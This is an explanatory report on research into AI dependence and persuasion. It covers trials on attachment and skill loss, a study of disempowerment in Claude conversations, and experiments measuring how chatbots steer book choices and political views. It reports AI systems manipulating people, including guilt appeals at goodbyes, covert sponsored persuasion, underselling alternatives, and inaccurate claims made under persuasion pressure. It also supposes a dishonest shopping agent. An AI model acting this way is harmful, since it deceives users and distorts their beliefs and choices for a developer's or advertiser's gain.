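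In this trial, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made almost no difference to attachment. Memory keeps people with a particular provider, as the example of the five-year user showed, but their emotional attachment in the trial came from the model's manner, which its developer sets. Developers can also discourage people from leaving a conversation. An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that five of six major companion apps answered goodbyes with guilt appeals and similar tactics, which increased engagement.

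The evidence is weaker over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and asked them to take a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. However, only 37 percent answered the second survey, and the study did not assign people to use the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people that found no overall effect of daily chats with an AI companion on loneliness or human relationships.

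Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, all of whom had chosen to use a companion app, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether within roughly a year. Some users protested when OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o, but strong attachment would have to be far more common than these studies suggest to keep most of a population using a chatbot.

### Skills that go unlearned

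People start delegating tasks to AI because it is quicker. They then get no practice, so doing the task alone becomes harder and delegating becomes more attractive. Researchers measure this by giving some people AI for a while, taking it away and testing everyone, including a control group. These trials come closest to measuring dependence itself because they compare people who have stopped using AI with people who never started.

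In a 2025 trial with about a thousand high-school students, those who had a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on math practice problems. On the exam, which they took without the tutor, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which describes the trial, points out that the researchers varied only the instructions and guardrails around the model, so any company offering a tutor can choose these too. OpenAI made such a choice with ChatGPT's study mode.

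Adults show a similar effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a task with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it, and they had not finished the task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but the developers chose how to use it, so the weaker ones may have delegated more.

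One trial, however, found that using AI helped students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it, some with AI and some without. On a test without AI right afterwards, students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. The advantage remained a week later.

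The results may conflict because the people in these trials used AI for different things. Someone who asks for an explanation still has to understand it, while someone who asks for the answer may skip the thinking the exercise was meant to teach. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who put in more effort themselves improved more, and the number of requests for help made no difference after the researchers controlled for effort and initial ability. In another trial in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI coached them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation.

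Everyone in these trials was learning something new, so the trials measured failure to gain a skill rather than loss of an existing one. An accountant with twenty years' experience might keep most of what they know after a year of delegating work to an AI. If so, a society would become dependent slowly, as new people entered each profession without learning to do the work unaided and the older staff who could teach them retired.

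### Using what everyone else uses

Economists usually take willingness to pay as evidence that a product makes people better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fails when a popular product harms people who don't use it. A student without Instagram at a university where everyone has it misses parties and jokes. That student may pay to join, but only to escape a problem Instagram's popularity created.

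The researchers used real incentives with more than 1,000 American college students to measure how much each valued access to TikTok and Instagram under different conditions. Brookings (2026) reports that almost all users were willing to pay for access with the platforms running as they do now. By this standard measure, which assumes that everyone else carries on as before, the platforms benefit their users.

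In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also asked the students to value a four-week deactivation across their whole campus, themselves included. This time, users were willing to pay for it to happen. Once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, the estimated benefit of both platforms became negative. They call this a product market trap, or collective trap, in which people actively use a product but would prefer it not to exist.

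The process can start when one friend opens an account, and each new user then makes it harder for those who haven't joined to stay out. This can happen even if no one is weak-willed or attached to the product. Such a trap is probably especially likely to form on a campus, where people see one another every day. People may also find giving up TikTok for four weeks more appealing than giving it up for good.

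Assistants don't connect people to their friends, so ChatGPT has no direct counterpart to this trap, but competition may have a similar effect. In Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues' *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom stated what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI platform for their teenager. The AI on offer had no limits to make it suitable for learning. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers that parents believed were using AI. BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) describes parents as feeling pressure to adopt the tools even though the long-term effects are uncertain.

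If grades are relative, a parent can believe that AI will leave the whole class knowing less and still buy it, because a child without it would come last. A freelance translator could face the same pressure if competitors all used AI to deliver in half the time. The translator could still do the work unaided, but clients would no longer pay for work done that slowly.

A definition of dependence that compares someone who quits with someone who never started does not fit collective traps well, because in a trap both are badly off. It is more useful to compare their situation with one in which nobody had started. People in a trap would be better off if they all quit together, but each would be worse off quitting alone, and nobody has arranged for them to quit at the same time.

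### What people hand over to Claude

Unlike trials, in which researchers tell people to use AI, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use it by choice, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they did the study.

The study concerns situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't true to their own values, or acts against those values. For example, somebody who cares about a local forest but is short of time might ask an assistant to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, the action taken in their name is not what they wanted, even though they understood the situation and judged it for themselves.

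A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They sorted it into three kinds and graded each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | It confirms a delusion or makes information up |
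| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to it |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant decisions, one at a time | The user delegates many decisions in many parts of life |

AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of the human grades. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

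Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076 percent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

Conversations about personal matters were much riskier than technical ones. Counting moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential for disempowerment, as did roughly 5 percent of those on society and culture and on health. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use, the rate was below 1 percent. Users typically asked for this kind of help, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to text back, and the assistant called a partner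 "toxic" or wrote the message for them word for word.

In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret sending a message don't go back and tell the assistant.

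To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different source, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed under 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models. But people may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the researchers can't separate these causes with this data.

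Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Approval was also above average where users had visibly taken on false beliefs. It was well below average where they had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, and in those conversations users had often already expressed regret. A developer who trains a model to win approval could therefore encourage disempowerment without meaning to. The researchers tested their own preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

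Conversations were graded separately for how much the user relied on Claude. At the severe end, people said they couldn't get through a day without it and asked things like "should I shower or eat first". In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user appeared to have no working support from other people. The more a user relied on Claude, the more often the conversation also had potential for disempowerment. This is a correlation, and a crisis could cause both, but it suggests that the people who find it hardest to do without an assistant are often the ones who give it the most say over what they believe and do.

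### When reliance becomes dependence

Sharma and colleagues agree with much of the objection that people have always relied on good tools and are better off for it. They don't consider someone disempowered for losing the ability to navigate by the stars if they have GPS, because the loss doesn't stop them from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. They also don't object to deference as such, since patients defer to doctors. The participants in Shi and colleagues' study had sensible reasons for choosing an AI, above all that it wouldn't judge them.

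The objection is right that most people in these studies came to no harm. But the threat model only requires that giving up the service would hurt, because whoever runs it can then change its terms, or what it tells people, without losing them. An excellent assistant can create more of this power than a mediocre one, since people will let their other arrangements lapse.

People can depend on a kind of service without depending on any one provider, as satellite navigation shows. The United States government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Users around the world had to accept this or do without. Today Europe, Russia and China run their own satellite systems, and an ordinary phone can combine several of them. Drivers are no better at reading maps than before, and probably worse, but no single government has as much power over their navigation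 as the United States once had.

Reliance becomes dependence when the loss from stopping is large and would take a long time to repair. A student who does 17 percent worse in one exam could perhaps catch up with a few weeks' work. A nurse who trained with an AI and has never checked a dose without it would be dependent on it, and her patients could be at risk if it became unavailable. None of the studies sets a threshold for dependence, and the right one probably varies with what is at stake.

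### From individual users to a whole society

A trial doesn't change the society around its participants. The mathematics students who lost their tutor still had a teacher and a textbook, and the people who talked to ChatGPT for a month still had friends who hadn't. If most of a society used assistants for tutoring and conversation, schools might cut tutoring, publishers might stop printing guides, and friends might get out of practice at listening. Giving up AI could then do far more harm than any trial has measured. It could also do less, because a withdrawal that hit everyone at once would give everyone a reason to rebuild the alternatives.

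The trials also lasted only from a single session to a few months, often with paid participants, while the threat model concerns years of voluntary use. Over years, the trends could continue or level off. Kirk and colleagues' participants already found the warm models less engaging by the fourth week.

Averages also hide differences between people. Dependence that affects one user in ten could be a serious public health problem, but the developer would still be far from having most of the population dependent on its service. To reach most people, the four processes would have to affect different groups, with lonely people becoming dependent through attachment, young people through skills they never learned, and many of the rest through competition with colleagues who use AI. This is plausible, but nobody has measured all four processes in the same population.

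Finally, these studies measure dependence on AI in general, not on any one company. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose "AI", but didn't name a supplier. Of the effects in the trials, only attachment to a particular model's manner would tie people to its developer.

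## How an assistant can steer what people choose

A developer gains little control over the people who depend on its assistant unless the assistant can also change what they do. Suppose a thousand people ask it for a restaurant, and 300 of them go to the noodle bar at the top of its list. All 300 may have gone because of the list, or they may have wanted noodles anyway. To find out, we would have to know where the same people would have eaten if the list had been different.

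### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this comparison into a measure of a firm's power. Performative power is the largest average change in a population that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1 / |*U*|) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))], with the sum running over every *u* in *U*

- *U* is the population, |*U*| is the number of people in it, and *u* is any one of them.
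- *F* is the set of changes the firm could make, and *f* is one such change, for example moving the noodle bar to the top.
- *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the same person would do if the firm made the change *f*.
- dist is a rule for measuring how far apart two outcomes are. If the outcome is the number of dinners a month at one chain, the distance can simply be the difference between the two numbers.
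- E is the expected value, which the formula needs because behaviour is partly a matter of chance.
- sup, short for supremum, picks out the largest average that the changes in *F* can produce.

Suppose a new ranking would bring a quarter of a city's residents to the chain for four more dinners a month and not change anyone else's habits. The average change is one dinner a month per resident, so *P* is at least 1.

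An investigator can use this measure without defining the firm's market, listing its competitors or understanding its algorithm. A rival that the investigator overlooks still lowers the measured effect, because some people will be using it. But the investigator must choose the population, the outcome, the distance and the set of possible changes, and *P* depends on these choices. "OpenAI's performative power" is therefore undefined until someone specifies which people, which behaviour and which changes to ChatGPT it covers.

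A firm needs a lot of performative power to profit by changing what people do, as well as by adapting to what they already do. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for firms that aim to predict accurately, the gain from changing people's behaviour is at most proportional to *P*.

They treat power and harm as separate, and a large *P* can be good for users. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers and sellers. Assistants that could cancel unwanted add-ons cut their users' spending by $13.70 a day, or $8.70 once the sellers had adjusted their prices. A real assistant that did this would steer people a great deal, to their benefit.

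### What rivals do to a firm's power

Hardt and colleagues studied competition using a model in which a firm accepts or rejects people, who can change something about themselves to get accepted. Their running example is online video makers who adapt to a recommendation algorithm, but a bank is a simpler example. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose credit score is above a cut-off, and an applicant values the loan at €500. The applicant will put up to €500 worth of effort into raising the score. If a cousin offers a loan worth €400 to the applicant, the bank's loan is worth only €100 more, so the applicant will put in at most €100 worth of effort.

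In general, if the service is worth γ and the best outside option is worth β, the surplus is Δγ = max(0, γ − β), and

*P* ≤ 2 × *L* × Δγ,

where *L* is the largest change in behaviour that one euro of effort can buy. Outside options reduce power because they reduce the surplus. Even a monopoly has none if its service is no better than the alternatives.

A monopoly bank with a single cut-off can't get every applicant to do as much as they are willing to. Applicants far above the cut-off don't need to do anything, and those far below it give up. If the bank can set a separate cut-off for each person, it can get all of them to do as much as they are willing to. The most powerful firm in the model is therefore a monopoly that personalises. This makes assistants a worrying case, because they write a separate answer for every user.

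Hardt and colleagues prove that if a second, identical bank is added, each bank has zero performative power in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its cut-off alone. If one bank raises its cut-off, applicants go to the other, where they face the same requirement as before, so their behaviour doesn't change. The model excludes lowering the cut-off, because the bank would lose money on bad loans. The result resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profit.

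The finding of zero power depends on strong assumptions, which assistants don't meet well. Applicants in the model know both banks' cut-offs, lose nothing by switching, and move to the better bank however small the difference. Someone who has used a personal agent for five years may lose a lot by switching, and someone who receives slanted advice may not know that a better offer exists. The banks are also perfect substitutes, but one assistant may have access to a user's email while another doesn't. Finally, the model rules out loss-making changes, but developers already run free assistants at a loss to win users.

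Hardt and colleagues also describe a market closer to one with locked-in users, where people are spread evenly over a number of firms and each firm can affect only its own share. Competition of this kind only divides the power to steer people. With three firms, each has a third of a monopoly's power, and if all three act together they have all of it.

The model is a better guide to what raises or lowers an assistant's power than to how much power it has. Participants in the model know the rule and deliberately adapt to it, whereas someone choosing a restaurant may not know that a rule affected the list. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments.

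### How much position matters in search

No investigator can test every change a firm might make, but *P* is a maximum, so the effect of any single change is a lower bound on it. Measuring that effect as a difference between two rates can also understate how many people changed their behaviour. If a new ranking leads ten people in a hundred to start choosing the noodle bar and four to stop, the noodle bar's share rises by only six points, even though fourteen people changed their choice.

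Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Search engines give each advert a score and put the highest-scoring one in the top slot. Adverts that barely won that slot are much like those that barely missed it, so any jump in clicks between the two groups is due to the slot itself. The top slot added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five for every thousand times an advert appeared. That was a gain of about 21 percent over the second slot's average of 0.02326. If each search counts as one member of the population, and the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on, *P* is at least 0.0048.

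In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) later measured the effect of position in ordinary search results without Google's cooperation. They built a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Eighty-five volunteers used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes.

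Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one. That gives a lower bound of 0.19 for this population of searches. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points, more than half. In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. But Google's top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it, so people were also responding to relevance.

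Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a 2017 case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. The company had displayed the service in prominent boxes and pushed rivals down the page. In searches where such boxes normally appear, the researchers found that moving the top result down one place while also adding adverts and boxes cut its clicks by 66 percent.

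They then estimated how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect. Suppose 80 percent of the site's referrals come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while it is in one of the top two places. Taking 80 percent of the 66 percent loss as a cautious average for the two places,

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

Google could redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a firm needs both a large market share and a strong effect on its own users to do this. More generally, if a firm reaches a share α of a population, its power over the whole population is at least α times its power over the people it reaches.

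The researchers had contacted the 85 volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission's case file reports a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain.

### The sponsored-book experiment

A search engine can reorder links, but an assistant can also argue for one of them. An early test, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), used a GPT-4 shopping assistant that subtly favoured one of two products. About 36 percent of participants would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one, and 39 percent didn't notice any steering. The purchase was hypothetical, though, and real shops offer more than two products.

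*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one that they expected to receive afterwards. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest, and somebody choosing at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

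There were five conditions:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page, with sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** an assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion:** the same screen, with an assistant that had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the same instructions, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
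- **Concealed persuasion:** instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The researchers randomly assigned each person in the chat groups one of five models. Three came from the American companies OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5) and Google (Gemini 3 Pro), and two from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

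| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference. The 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be due to chance. Telling the assistant to persuade raised the figure by another 34.4 points, and the five models didn't differ significantly.

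The experiment had no condition in which a search page showed persuasive descriptions of the sponsored books, so some of the effect might come from persuasive writing rather than from the conversation.

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. Nearly all the descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives or emotional language, and many linked the book to something the user had said. Outright false claims were rare. The models also undersold the other books by adding warnings or describing them in flat phrases that gave no reason to read them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more underselling, and this correlation was stronger than the one for any form of praise. But the models chose their own tactics, so the correlation does not show that underselling caused those choices. Users might find underselling hard to object to,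 because each lukewarm description could be a fair opinion on its own.

### Labels, detection and second thoughts

The share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the first three groups took part in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed groups in February. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants took the label as a fact about the book and did not realise that the assistant's advice was sales talk.

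Other studies of labels had broadly similar results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, warnings about an AI that flatters its users slightly reduced trust in it but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labelling a chatbot as AI did not reduce its influence on a policy question, even though almost everyone remembered the label. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce it. The warning in the book experiment was similar to such a disclosure, so wording or context may matter.

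Few people noticed the steering. In the chat persuasion condition, only 22.3 percent reported bias, although those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted. When the model was instructed to hide its intent, 14.6 percent reported bias. Hiding its intent made the assistant less persuasive, mainly because it described the other books more fairly. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell by about 20 points but was still well above the level for placement alone. A developer who steered people secretly would therefore lose only part of the effect.

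After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had really convinced people, because otherwise those it had persuaded would have taken the dollar. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that few of them cared much about their choice.

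The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping the sponsored book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. Most people still kept it after learning that the assistant had pushed it. They may simply have come to like the book, in which case exposing this kind of steering would not easily undo it.

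### A lower bound for an assistant

The experiment gives a lower bound on performative power for this task. Let *U* be readers like the participants, and let *z*(*u*) be 1 if a person chooses a sponsored book and 0 if not. The distance is the difference between the two values, and the change *f* is the instruction to persuade. The right starting point is chat placement, because the screen and the order of the books stay the same and only the assistant's instructions differ. Then

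*P* ≥ |0.612 − 0.268| = 0.344.

The instruction changed the choice of at least 34% of people. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect is probably between 28 and 41 percentage points. Subtracting the search result instead would give 38.8 points, but that figure would mix the effect of persuasion with that of moving from a search page to a chat.

The developer's full power in this setting would be greater, because *F* also contains cruder changes, such as showing only sponsored books. That would bring the share close to 100 percent, as long as people didn't leave. The experiment also picked sponsored books at random, whereas real advertisers would pay to promote books to the readers most likely to want them.

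In another respect, the bound overstates what a developer could do to a society. The assistant found the five books that best matched each request and promoted one of them, so a fan of crime novels could be steered from one crime novel to another. The sponsored book also varied from person to person. It would be much harder to get 34 percent of all readers, including those who dislike the genre, to choose the same book, and the experiment didn't test this.

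Estimating an assistant's power over a whole population requires multiplying the bound by the share of people the assistant reaches. Assistants send French online shops less than 5 percent of their visitors, so even if the bound applied to all of those visitors, it would amount to at most 0.05 × 0.344, or about 1.7 percent of all visits. If the share rose to 25 percent, the bound would rise to 8.6 percent. For now, low use limits an assistant's power over shopping more than any lack of persuasiveness does.

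### Costly and repeated choices

Participants paid nothing for their book and could lose little by choosing badly. They also had nobody to consult, since the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Someone buying a €900 fridge may read reviews, visit a shop and ask a partner, and each of these alternatives would reduce the assistant's power. But a buyer who finds fridges confusing might rely on the assistant more than a keen reader choosing a novel would. Salvi and colleagues list financial products and electronics among the cases that still need testing.

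Repeated choices raise another problem, because a single session can't show whether the same people give way each time. If one suggestible third of users always follows the assistant, then after ten purchases it has still steered only 34 percent of them. If instead every user has an independent 34.4 percent chance each time, the share it has steered at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.344)^10 ≈ 0.985.

These societies are very different, but both are consistent with the experiment. People may also learn from experience. A few disappointing books could make a user sceptical, while several good ones could build trust that the developer might later exploit.

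Evidence from ordinary use doesn't settle whether assistants steer what people choose. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations in which someone wanted help with a purchase. The assistant suggested products or places to buy in 52 of them, but no user later reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase. People generally stop typing once they have their answer, so the transcripts don't record what they did next. Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and the sample came from that company's database.

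Surveys have the opposite weakness. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5 percent of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. This counts anyone who had done so even once. If every user surveyed had asked for shopping advice 20 times, a chance of about 4 percent of buying each time would be enough to produce that figure. Some of the buyers would also have bought the same thing without the chatbot.

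A developer can test how its assistant affects purchases more easily than outsiders can. It can give the assistant different instructions for random groups of users and, where purchases go through its own service, see what each group buys. Outsiders would need a tool like Powermeter for assistants, with access to both the conversation and the purchase.

### Why clicks and books are not comparable

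The bound from the book experiment is about 72 times the one from search advertising, but the two bounds measure different things, so it doesn't follow that assistants are 72 times as powerful as search engines.

| | Search adverts | Google results | Sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the population | One search | One search | One person |
| Change by the firm | Top slot instead of second | Top result moved down one place | Assistant told to persuade |
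| Outcome | Click on the advert | Click on that result | Choice of a sponsored book |
| Lower bound on *P* | 0.0048 | 0.19 | 0.344 |

Most people who search don't click on an advert, so even if the top slot had doubled the click rate, it would have added only 0.023 clicks per impression. In the book experiment everyone had to choose something, so there were far more choices to redirect. The percentage increases aren't directly comparable either. The top slot raised clicks by 21 percent and persuasion raised sponsored choices by 128 percent, but the top slot only moves an advert up one place, while persuasion rewrites everything the assistant says about every book.

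The results also show that it is easier to change which link people click than which product they choose. Position had a large effect on clicks in Powermeter, but sponsored books at the top of the search page were chosen barely more often than chance would predict. This is probably because clicking a link doesn't commit people to anything, while people choosing a book to own will look further down the page.

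### When an agent makes the choice

In the book experiment, the user always made the final choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes this kind of help, in which an assistant makes a shortlist, from delegation, in which an agent picks one product and the user only approves it. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is already moving towards delegation, with automatic shopping carts and routine purchases.

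In that paper's theoretical model, the agent honestly picks the best product, and the user approves anything that is better than buying nothing. An honest agent can save people from being misled by whichever feature stands out most. But under the same approval rule, a dishonest agent could get a much worse product approved. If the best kettle is worth €20 more to the user than its price, and another is worth only €2 more than its price, the user would approve either. The agent could then choose the worse kettle because its seller had paid the agent's developer. It wouldn't need to persuade the user, because the user would never see the better kettle.

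Researchers can test part of this without human participants. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping page. The experiments randomly vary the products' positions, prices, ratings and "Sponsored" tags to measure how each affects the agent's choice. The same method could show whether a change to an agent's instructions shifts its purchases towards one seller. Researchers would still need human participants to find out how often users reject the agent's picks, and whether they keep checking them after the first fifty orders have turned out fine.

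## How feeds and chatbots change what people believe

Few people have a settled opinion about which crime novel to read next, so an assistant that promotes one meets little resistance. Political views are harder to change because many people have held theirs for decades, among friends and relatives who agree.

Most experiments on political persuasion by chatbots use the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards. A ten-point effect isn't a ten-point swing in votes, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 20 will still vote for the other one.

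### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known election experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

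In one experiment, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the first effect was roughly four times that of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the 2025 elections there, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics, opinions shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

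One plausible reason for the differences is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, a developer would have most influence over questions people haven't made up their minds about, such as a referendum on an unfamiliar subject.

### Which levers make a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

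| Lever | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Fitting the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

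The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in the later stages of their training. The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. For each reply, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts, and the second model picked one.

Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. This conflicts with Hardt and colleagues' theory, in which the most powerful firm treats each person differently. But the models in these experiments were given only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A personal agent that has read someone's email for a year has far more information, and these experiments can't show how much difference that extra information would make.

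People other than AI developers can also use these methods. Choosing between drafts raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A persuasive model by itself therefore wouldn't give a developer much of an advantage, but an audience that already talks to the model every day is scarce.

### More claims, less accuracy

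The persuasive models made more factual claims. In the same experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

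With every setting chosen to maximise persuasion, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Almost 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author on both this study and Lin's, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

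The false claims seem to be a by-product of this pressure, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Fact-checking may therefore not be enough to protect the public, because a developer could have its assistant argue for one side using only true statements and leave out the ones that favour the other.

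Not every model becomes more persuasive when told to use facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, assigned 19,145 people to talk with one of seven newer models, do an unrelated task or, in some cases, see a campaign advert. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which told the model to use facts. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Opinions changed more in conversations where the model urged people to take some action, but not in those where it cited sources and numbers. The models chose their own tactics, so this pattern could partly reflect which tactics they used with people who were already changing their minds.

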